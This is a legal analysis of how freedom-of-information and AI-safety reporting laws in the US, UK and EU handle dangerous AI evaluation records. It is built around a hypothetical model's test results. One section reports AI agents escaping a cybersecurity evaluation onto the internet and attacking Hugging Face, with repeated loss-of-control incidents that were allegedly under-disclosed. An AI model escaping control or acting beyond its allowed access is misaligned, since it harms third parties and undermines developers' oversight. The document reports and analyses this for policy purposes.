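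Officials are not allowed to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. They can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. This may matter in the Protect Democracy case. In August The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and the complaint quotes an unnamed White House official saying the same. By October the government was claiming Exemption 1 for the framework. Officials may have classified it in the meantime, or the earlier description may have been careless.

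The claim is also surprising for messages to AI companies, because only people with a security clearance and a need to know may receive classified information. Some company staff do have clearances, though, so the claim could still be valid. Judges can ask for an explanation, but they usually defer to a detailed sworn statement about national security.

### Statutes that forbid release

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute exempts from disclosure. That statute must either leave officials no discretion over withholding, or set particular criteria for withholding or identify particular types of information to be withheld. If Congress passed the statute after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3.

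The law on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US controls most tightly, shows how narrow such a statute can be. Under 42 U.S.C. 262a, agencies must withhold registration papers that reveal which laboratory holds which agent, as well as details of a laboratory's security. They must also withhold identifying parts of inspection reports if release would endanger public health or safety. The statute does not cover general knowledge about the pathogens, so it would not protect a transcript in which Heron explained how to grow a select agent.

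The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists no statute on AI evaluations. The list includes only statutes that courts have accepted, so there could be one that no court has considered. Several existing laws could still protect parts of an evaluation record.

| Statute | What it protects | Use for the Heron file |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Restricted data on nuclear weapons and materials | Answers about nuclear weapon design |
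| Export Control Reform Act | Information about export licence applications | Test results that Aldermoor filed with an application |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Descriptions of cyber threats and defences shared with the government | Some results of cyber tests |
| National Construction Safety Team Act | Information NIST receives while investigating a building failure, if release might jeopardise public safety | None |

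The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which is not on the Justice Department's list, could be the most useful statute for cyber evaluations. It covers information that describes a security vulnerability or a way to defeat a security control. A transcript in which Heron breaks into a test network could contain both, but the developer would have to share it under the Act's terms. The government is relying on the Act in the Protect Democracy case, where it seems a less natural fit because a list of approved customers does not obviously describe a cyber threat. Congress passed the Act with an expiry date and let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Information shared before a lapse stays protected, but a developer may hesitate to share more.

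There is no equivalent for biological and chemical tests. In the building safety law, Congress already trusted NIST's director to decide when information is too dangerous to release, and it could easily write a similar provision for AI evaluations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already exempts some reports by developers from the state's public records act.

With a federal exemption for dangerous evaluation material, officials would no longer have to stretch other exemptions to cover it, and developers might share more of it. The main objection is that officials could describe almost any unwelcome result as dangerous. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the exemption to prompts, answer keys and transcripts, requiring officials to determine in writing that the material is dangerous, and setting a date for review. An evaluation's conclusion and overall scores would then remain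 subject to the ordinary disclosure rules.

### A company's secrets

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. Courts used to ask whether release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual shops received from the federal food stamp programme. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. It did not decide whether that promise is necessary.

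Aldermoor could probably protect its report and prompt under Exemption 4, because it developed both for a commercial product, keeps them private, and gave them to CAISI in confidence. But the exemption covers confidential commercial information whether or not it is dangerous. It might even cover errors in the company's marking, and it would not cover the dangerous prompt if Aldermoor had already posted it online.

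A university that found the same prompt could have less protection from disclosure than Aldermoor, because its findings might not count as commercial information, however dangerous they were. The D.C. Circuit held in 1974 that a non-commercial scientist's research design was not a trade secret or commercial information. In 2023 it held that information does not become commercial just because its release would have commercial consequences.

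CAISI's transcripts raise a different problem because the government produced them itself rather than obtaining them from someone else. It could still redact passages that revealed Aldermoor's confidential information.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) can partly fill this gap. In a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment or other resources to a joint project, but the laboratory doesn't pay the partner. The statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, protects confidential commercial information that the partner provides. It also lets the laboratory withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential commercial information had the partner supplied them. CAISI could use this provision to withhold its transcripts. Five years is longer than most AI models stay in use, but a method for making a pathogen more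 dangerous could still help an attacker after that.

CAISI does use CRADAs. NIST describes its agreement with OpenMined as one, and members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium also signed one. It is less clear whether CAISI has CRADAs with the companies whose models it tests. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements, which were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. CIO Dive describes the later arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only as agreements. The statute defines a CRADA by what the parties contribute to the research, so an agreement may qualify even if its title doesn't call it a CRADA. But Aldermoor would be safer with an agreement that expressly relied on the statute.

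CAISI also tests models without a developer's help. NIST has published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models that anyone can download. If such a test produced dangerous biological transcripts, CAISI would probably have no confidential company information or CRADA to justify withholding them. The developer could not fix copies that people had already downloaded, so the transcripts could stay useful to attackers for a long time. The government's best option would be to classify them.

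### Internal advice and foreseeable harm

Exemption 5 covers communications within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. It often protects advice that officials give before a decision, such as the two scientists' memo to CAISI's director, because officials might be less frank if the public could read it. The protection for such advice ends after 25 years.

Since 2016, an agency that relies on an exemption has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects. The D.C. Circuit applied this requirement in *Amara Emuwa v. DHS* (2024), where four people who had been refused asylum requested the assessments in which officers had recommended refusal. The agency released the factual parts and withheld the analysis. Its chief FOIA officer explained that asylum officers would write less openly if their reasoning became public.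 She added that applicants could use the reasoning to fabricate better evidence, and that this risk would make officers even more cautious.

The court accepted her explanation. It required the agency to show that release *would* discourage frank advice, not just that it might, but allowed the agency to consider similar documents as a group. The risk of fraud supported the argument about frankness and was not a separate reason for secrecy. CAISI could similarly argue that its scientists would leave important details out of their memos if a terrorist might read them.

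The privilege would protect the memo better than the evidence behind it. Courts generally treat facts as outside the privilege unless releasing them would reveal the deliberations. In *Emuwa*, the agency could withhold the officers' discussion of their sources because it was part of the analysis. CAISI might similarly withhold a short selection of transcripts that its scientists chose to support their advice, but it would struggle to withhold the full set or a plain table of scores.

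Exemption 5 may not cover a report written with officials from another country. In the Rio Grande case, the D.C. Circuit sent one Exemption 5 claim back to the lower court because Mexican officials might have helped write the report. If they had, it might not count as a communication between US agencies. CAISI has worked with the UK's AI Security Institute, so officials should not assume that the exemption covers a joint report.

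The harm an agency must show depends on the exemption. The Second Circuit held in 2022 that Exemption 4 requires foreseeable harm to the commercial or financial interests of whoever supplied the information. An agency relying on Exemption 4 could therefore prove that a prompt was dangerous and still lose if the company had no commercial interest left in keeping it secret. Danger to the public is directly relevant under Exemption 7(F), and under Exemption 1 if it also endangers national security. Under Exemption 3, the agency does not have to show harm separately, because Congress has already decided that the information should stay secret.

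### Removing the dangerous parts

An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. CAISI could not withhold an entire 40-page report just because four pages contained dangerous prompts. It would have to release the report with the prompts removed, mark each deletion and normally identify the exemption that applies.

Removing only the dangerous words from a record may not keep the information secret. Suppose CAISI has 80 questions, 20 on each of four laboratory skills, and Heron answers 52 correctly. CAISI blacks out the score for one skill but leaves the total and the other three scores, which are 11, 12 and 10. Anyone can subtract these three scores from 52 and find that Heron answered 19 of the 20 questions on the remaining skill correctly. To prevent this, CAISI would also have to remove the total or a second score, provided an exemption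 covered the information that the calculation reveals.

Combinations like this are easier to withhold if they are classified, because Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts that reveal something more when put together. The other exemptions have no equally clear rule, so CAISI would have to persuade a judge that the harmless facts could not reasonably be separated from the exempt ones.

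In a lawsuit, the agency normally provides an index that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. If CAISI's index listed "successful prompts, virology, 60 pages", attackers would learn that Heron was worth trying. CAISI could use a less specific description and give the judge a fuller one in private. In the Protect Democracy case, the government said it could release no part of the 60 pages, although its own index disclosed the framework's title, date and length.

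### Giving a record to one outsider

A journalist who receives a record under FOIA is free to publish it. CAISI could not release the Heron transcripts under FOIA only to a biologist who agreed to keep them secret. Officials worried about this restriction in 2012 when they considered how to share unpublished H5N1 influenza research with selected scientists.

Sharing a record outside FOIA is more flexible, but it can weaken a later refusal to release the same record. In 1978 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Interior Department could not withhold documents from North Dakota after voluntarily giving them to an environmental group. If CAISI gave the prompt to one friendly researcher without restrictions, a judge might find that it had given up the exemption. Even if the exemption still applied, CAISI would find it harder to argue that release was dangerous. It could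 reduce both problems by sharing the prompt only with people who needed it for CAISI's work and had agreed in writing to keep it confidential.

Releasing a similar document matters much less. In *Emuwa* the applicants pointed out that the government had sometimes released other asylum assessments, but the court held that the government had not forfeited the exemption by doing so. CAISI could therefore publish transcripts from a harmless test and still withhold the dangerous ones from Heron.

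Sharing with outside companies may also become an issue in the Protect Democracy case. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. If the companies had a copy, the government will find it harder to describe the text as internal advice. The government also invokes the presidential communications privilege under Exemption 5. That privilege can cover final documents, but sharing the text could weaken this claim too.

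### Who can sue

If CAISI refuses the request, the journalist must normally appeal within the agency before suing in federal court, but can usually sue straight away if CAISI misses its deadline. The judge considers the matter afresh and can read the records in private, and CAISI has to justify each refusal.

Agencies usually have to tell a company when someone requests its confidential information and let it object. If CAISI decides to release the information anyway, Aldermoor can also go to court to block the release. A separate criminal law forbids officials from disclosing trade secrets without authority, which gives Aldermoor a strong argument.

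People who might suffer from an attack have no similar right under FOIA. Most exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to. If CAISI mistakenly decided that an unclassified transcript was harmless, a biosecurity expert could warn officials but would probably have no basis for a lawsuit. Aldermoor could sue, but only to protect its own interests.

### The United Kingdom

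Section 38 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets a public authority withhold information if releasing it would, or would be likely to, endanger someone's health or safety. The Act applies to the AI Security Institute because the institute is part of a government department. Its officials could therefore argue that a transcript would help someone carry out an attack, without having to show that they had compiled it for law enforcement.

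They would still have to weigh the danger against the public interest in release. The same test applies to section 24, which protects national security, and section 43, which protects trade secrets and commercial interests, but not to section 23, which covers information from or about the intelligence and security agencies. If one of those agencies had contributed to a test of Heron, the Institute could withhold that contribution without considering the public interest.

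A requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can order release, and either side can then appeal to a tribunal. This is cheaper than a US lawsuit. But a minister can certify that section 24 applies, which makes the national security claim much harder to challenge.

### The five layers

The table assumes that Heron's tests concern biology, that Aldermoor has kept its material private, and that nobody has yet classified the file.

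| Layer | If Aldermoor supplied it | If CAISI produced it | Main UK exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Exemption 4 may apply until Aldermoor publishes it | CAISI must probably release a final conclusion unless it classifies it | Sections 24 and 43, but the case for release is strong |
| Scores | Exemption 4 probably applies | CAISI must probably release the totals; a CRADA or classification could protect detailed results | Sections 24 and 43 |
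| Method | Exemption 4 probably covers private prompts and tools | CAISI must probably release the general design; a CRADA or classification could protect the prompts | Sections 24, 38 and 43 |
| Test items | Exemption 4 probably covers private questions and answer keys | Protection is weak without a CRADA or classification | Sections 24 and 38 |
| Transcripts | Exemption 4 probably applies | A CRADA could protect them for up to five years; otherwise CAISI would need classification or a doubtful claim under Exemption 7(F) | Sections 24 and 38 |

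## Laws that require developers to publish safety reports

Freedom of information laws cover a company's test records only after the government has obtained them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require AI developers to report on the dangers of their own models. None of these laws makes a developer publish a transcript or a scoring key. The laws differ most in how much the regulator sees.

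### What California makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

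Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report needs little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. The framework is a separate public document that explains how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model might reach one.

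The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

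The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. If Heron only repeated a textbook, Aldermoor could treat the resulting risk as outside the law. This judgement is hard for outsiders to check, because a model that collects scattered facts and corrects a novice's mistakes may be far more helpful than any of its sources.

If Aldermoor were a large developer, it could probably satisfy the law with three sentences saying that it ran a biological trial with 120 novices and a written test, that Heron did not reach the threshold for uplift, and that no outside evaluators took part. The statute does not explicitly require a summary to include scores, confidence intervals or a description of how the testers elicited Heron's best performance. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's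 SB 53* lists requirements to disclose testing among the provisions that legislators removed before passing the narrower law.

### What a developer may black out

A developer may redact information where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It may not redact information merely because it is embarrassing. The public safety ground fills the gap in the federal FOIA. Aldermoor could use it to black out a prompt that defeats Heron's safeguards, even if the prompt had no commercial value. The trade secrets ground is narrower than FOIA's Exemption 4, which also covers other confidential commercial information.

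A developer that redacts something must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published document, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. Aldermoor might write, "We removed two prompts that bypassed Heron's safeguards, to protect public safety." If that description would point attackers to a weakness, Aldermoor could write only, "We removed technical details to protect public safety." This flexibility is sensible, but explanations will tend to be vaguer when the redacted material is more dangerous.

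The law requires only summaries, so most hazardous material will never need redacting. Aldermoor can leave the prompts, questions and transcripts out of its report. The redaction rules don't apply to material that was never in the document, so Aldermoor would not have to mark the omission, justify it or keep the originals.

This makes the number of redactions a poor measure of openness. Aldermoor might publish a 40-page report with six blacked-out passages, while a competitor publishes two paragraphs with none. Both could comply with the law. The competitor would have disclosed much less, but only Aldermoor would have redactions to defend if the attorney general investigated.

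There is a good safety argument for short summaries. Nobody can recover a prompt from a badly redacted file if the prompt was never in it, and readers can't work out a withheld score by subtracting the others from a total if the report has no detailed scores. But outsiders would need a fuller report to check the developer's conclusion, and the law gives the developer little reason to write one.

### Who checks the report

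SB 53 does not require developers to get their redactions approved, before or after publication, or to give the state an unredacted copy of the transparency report. The attorney general could demand one during an investigation, and the five-year retention rule makes it more likely that the material will still exist.

The main legal check on the content is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

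Aldermoor's result shows how much room this leaves. The statement "Heron did not reach our threshold in this trial" is accurate because the measured improvement fell short of a doubling, but "Heron does not meaningfully help novices" would be much harder to defend because the data are also compatible with a tripling of the success rate.

SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect an employee who gives evaluation scores to a journalist.

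Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that published a misleading statement would break the law but could not be fined under it.

### California's confidential reports

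Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Without this rule, the state might not learn about a powerful model that a company used for its own research but never released.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An incident report gives the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies as critical and whether it involved internal use. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to an online portal that accepts both the summaries and the incident reports confidentially.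 The public can also use the portal to report incidents.

The California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA, does not apply to these submissions. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits on public access, and the legislature's reason was that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption covers whole reports, so OES can refuse to release even the date of an incident, whereas FOIA would require a federal agency to release the harmless parts of a record.

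The confidential submissions are also brief. OES does not automatically receive Heron's transcripts or test questions, so it doesn't have to guard a collection of every major developer's dangerous files. But if Aldermoor wrote that the risk from its internal use of Heron was low, officials would have little evidence to check the claim against.

California's Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share incident reports with the governor, legislators, other state agencies and the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. A copy sent to a federal agency could become a federal record, which California's public records exemption would not protect. To withhold it, the agency would need a FOIA exemption, probably Exemption 4.

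From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train frontier models, so anonymity may be hard to preserve. If the report described one theft of model weights and the press had covered one that year, readers could identify the company. OES could use broader categories, but the report would be less informative. The law doesn't require the annual report to cover the internal-use summaries.

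### An attack outside the law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

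The gap comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a serious attack on a website that hurts no one would not qualify on this ground. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the statute defines that risk in terms of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Finally, a model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

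OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On 16 November the state sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

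The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. These allegations concern documents that investigators demanded, whereas SB 53's redaction rules cover documents that developers publish. But if the allegations are accurate, the attorney general might also struggle to obtain the unredacted originals that SB 53 requires developers to keep. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a redaction in an SB 53 transparency report.

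### New York's final version

Many summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act describe a version that never took effect. That version would have required developers to show the attorney general their unredacted safety protocols on request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It would also have required them to keep enough information about their tests and results for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure. Aldermoor would probably have had to preserve Heron's prompts, task sheets and marking scheme.

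Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and omits both of those requirements. Its redaction clause is almost identical to California's, with the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain and five-year retention period.

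Large developers must send summaries of the risks of using their models internally to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred. New York uses California's definition of an incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall outside this law too. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's law omits California's whistleblower protections.

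New York's office, unlike OES, can make rules that add reporting or publication duties. The statute specifically mentions sending frameworks to the office and providing information after an incident. The office could try to require unredacted frameworks, and perhaps fuller evaluation results. It would need staff who could understand and protect this material, and it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general, who enforces the law, announced a separate AI unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

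New York's Freedom of Information Law does not apply to incident reports, but the exemption for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. New York seems to have adapted the clause from California's law, which puts the duty in the earlier section. A judge would probably correct the mistake, because otherwise the exemption would not cover these summaries at all.

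Even without that exemption, New York's general public records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose disclosure could endanger someone's life or safety. Those grounds would matter more if the office started collecting unredacted frameworks, which the RAISE Act's own exemptions do not mention.

Narayan suggests that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Regulators could then compare what a company had told each of them. But each additional recipient could leak the reports, and New York's exemption would not bind agencies in other states.

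### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois has added a requirement for an annual outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws.

The auditor reports on whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, much as in California. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy, so a private auditor may see evidence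 that they do not.

The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. If Aldermoor offered Heron for three years, it would have to keep its first audit report until eight years after launch. This rule suits biological information better than California's fixed period, because a method can remain dangerous after the model that revealed it is withdrawn.

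### Federal law and the state reports

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If Aldermoor's testing agreement with CAISI required secrecy, the company might cite the contract exception to argue that it could not publish even a summary of the joint tests. A court would have to decide whether the conflict was strict, or whether Aldermoor could still summarise its own work.

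On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would still need a federal statute, a valid agency rule or a court victory. AEI's comparison *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as enacted. New York was registering developers in November.

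Developers could also argue that mandatory reports violate their freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A summary of Heron's test results is closer to an ordinary factual warning about a product. But the prediction that Heron might contribute to a catastrophe is partly opinion, so that part of the report would be easier to challenge.

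A milder federal measure could also change what the states learn about incidents. California and New York can each let developers satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, but California would not, so its Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving reports from companies that chose the federal standard.

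### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm from weapons or cyberattacks. The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. A company that does not sign must show that it complies by other means. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

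Signatories must give a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the EU market. The Office can allow up to 15 more working days if it receives an interim report. The full report must contain all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how the evaluators designed and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can request more.

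Aldermoor would therefore have to send the AI Office material from all five layers of its record, including some of Heron's answers. It could not redact this copy unless national security law required it to. That exception might apply if the US government classified some of Heron's results. European officials could then be missing the most serious findings and have no power to demand them.

Signatories to the EU code of practice publish only a summary of the report for the public, and only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level, but it can omit details that would weaken safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. California's duty to publish summaries does not depend on whether they are necessary to assess or reduce risk, so a company that sells the same model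 in both places cannot rely on the EU condition to avoid publishing one.

The Code's incident rules are broader than California's. They set reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model is five days, even if nobody is hurt. The rules may not cover an attack by a research model that the developer has never put on the market.

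Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information. The protected interests include trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure those data, and must delete them once they no longer need them. These limits matter because the AI Office could end up holding dangerous test results from many developers.

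EU citizens and residents can still request the files under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives them a right of access to documents held by the Commission, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security, however strong the public interest in disclosure. In *Sison v Council* (2007), a man on the EU's terrorism list asked for the documents behind his listing, and the Court of Justice held that institutions have wide discretion when they apply this exception. A transcript in which Heron gave useful weapons advice would probably fall under the exception.

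The Commission would find it harder to withhold harmless details, such as an error in Aldermoor's marking. It could argue that release would hurt the company's commercial interests or undermine an investigation, but it would still have to release the details if there were an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also release any parts of a document that no exception covers.

The closest precedent may come from medicine. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a partly redacted clinical study report. The Court of Justice held that the agency did not have to presume the whole report was confidential, and that the company had to explain specifically how release would harm it. A model report is similar, because a company also gives it to a regulator as evidence about a product's safety.

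The Commission could reply that model reports are more like investigation files. EU courts have let it presume that some of those files, including those on government subsidies to companies, are confidential as a whole. Article 78 would support this argument, but the courts have not settled how the article fits with the right of access. The UK has no comparable law requiring developers to publish safety reports.

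### Who sees what

The table shows the default position. Investigators may be able to obtain more, and developers can publish more than the law requires.

| Law | The public | The regulator | Only the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The framework and summaries of pre-release risk assessments, with any redactions explained as far as is safe | The published documents, plus confidential incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Redacted passages, full test results, prompts, test items and transcripts |
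| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same kinds of document as in California, plus a list of registered large developers | The same kinds of report as in California, plus anything the new office requires by rule | The same material as in California, unless the office requires it |
| Illinois, audit reports only, from 1 January 2027 | A high-level summary and a redacted audit report | A redacted audit report | The unredacted audit report, which the auditor has also seen |
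| EU, Code of Practice | A summarised model report, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full model report, including test methods and sample outputs, plus serious incident reports | Remaining test items and transcripts, unless the AI Office requests them |

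## Government testing and the move to classified results

State laws on frontier AI rely mostly on what developers report about their own models. The federal government can test the models itself through CAISI, but it has never settled on a practice for publishing the results. In June 2026 the White House moved part of this work into classified channels.

### Forty evaluations, few reports

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. By then the Trump administration had renegotiated the 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026).

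Most of those evaluations did not lead to a public report. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes a joint test with the UK from late 2024, a report on several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek from September 2025, and one on DeepSeek V4 Pro from May 2026. The list omits at least one report, in which NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. One report may also draw on several evaluations, but neither point comes close to explaining the gap between the number of evaluations and the number of public reports.

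The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the companies' 2024 agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI's predecessor published full reports on only two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from 2024.

### What section 3 makes secret

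President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the government's signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a new testing system within 60 days. They had to consult the director of NIST, among others. CAISI does not appear in the section.

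The three bodies must set up a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold. The order gives no further public definition of a covered model.

In the order, the word "classified" describes the process. The order doesn't separately classify the threshold, the scores or the names of the covered models. Officials could still decide to classify any of these under the general rules on national security information, and a score on a secret test is an obvious candidate. Because that would be a separate decision, a different administration could publish the list of covered models without changing the order.

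The order directs the agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It gives no standard for what is appropriate, does not mention the public, and leaves unclear who decides. In a letter discussed below, Senator Ted Budd reads the order as giving this decision to the NSA's director. However, the sentence about the director covers only the "determination", which most naturally means the threshold or the designation of a model. Read literally, the order has the agencies that run the process decide together what to share, although the NSA will probably have the most influence because it knows the tests best.

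Suppose the NSA gives Aldermoor's model Heron 50 secret hacking tasks and Heron completes 31. If officials told Aldermoor only that Heron is a covered model, the company would know that the government wanted early access, but not which abilities had worried the testers or whether they had made a mistake. If officials added the score, Aldermoor could compare Heron with its next model. If they also shared the tasks, its engineers could look for errors and build better safeguards, but the tasks might end up in training data and make the test unreliable. That risk is a reasonable ground for keeping the tasks secret, even from a trusted company, but a much weaker one for keeping the score secret.

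Sharing classified results with researchers is harder because many of them lack security clearance. The agencies would have to find researchers who have it or write an unclassified version.

A separate set of confidentiality terms protects the developers. Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), a company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves open whether these terms cover the test results as well as access to the model, and it does not provide for them to lapse once the model is on sale. A company that negotiated broad terms could therefore keep a government finding unpublished for years. The terms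 would not override FOIA, so officials would still need an exemption to withhold the finding from a requester, such as Exemption 1 for properly classified information.

The section covers only cyber capability and creates no classified process for biological, chemical or nuclear tests. Under subsection (c), it cannot be read as a licensing scheme, so a developer may decline to take part and still release its model.

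### The reported pause

On 9 June, a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

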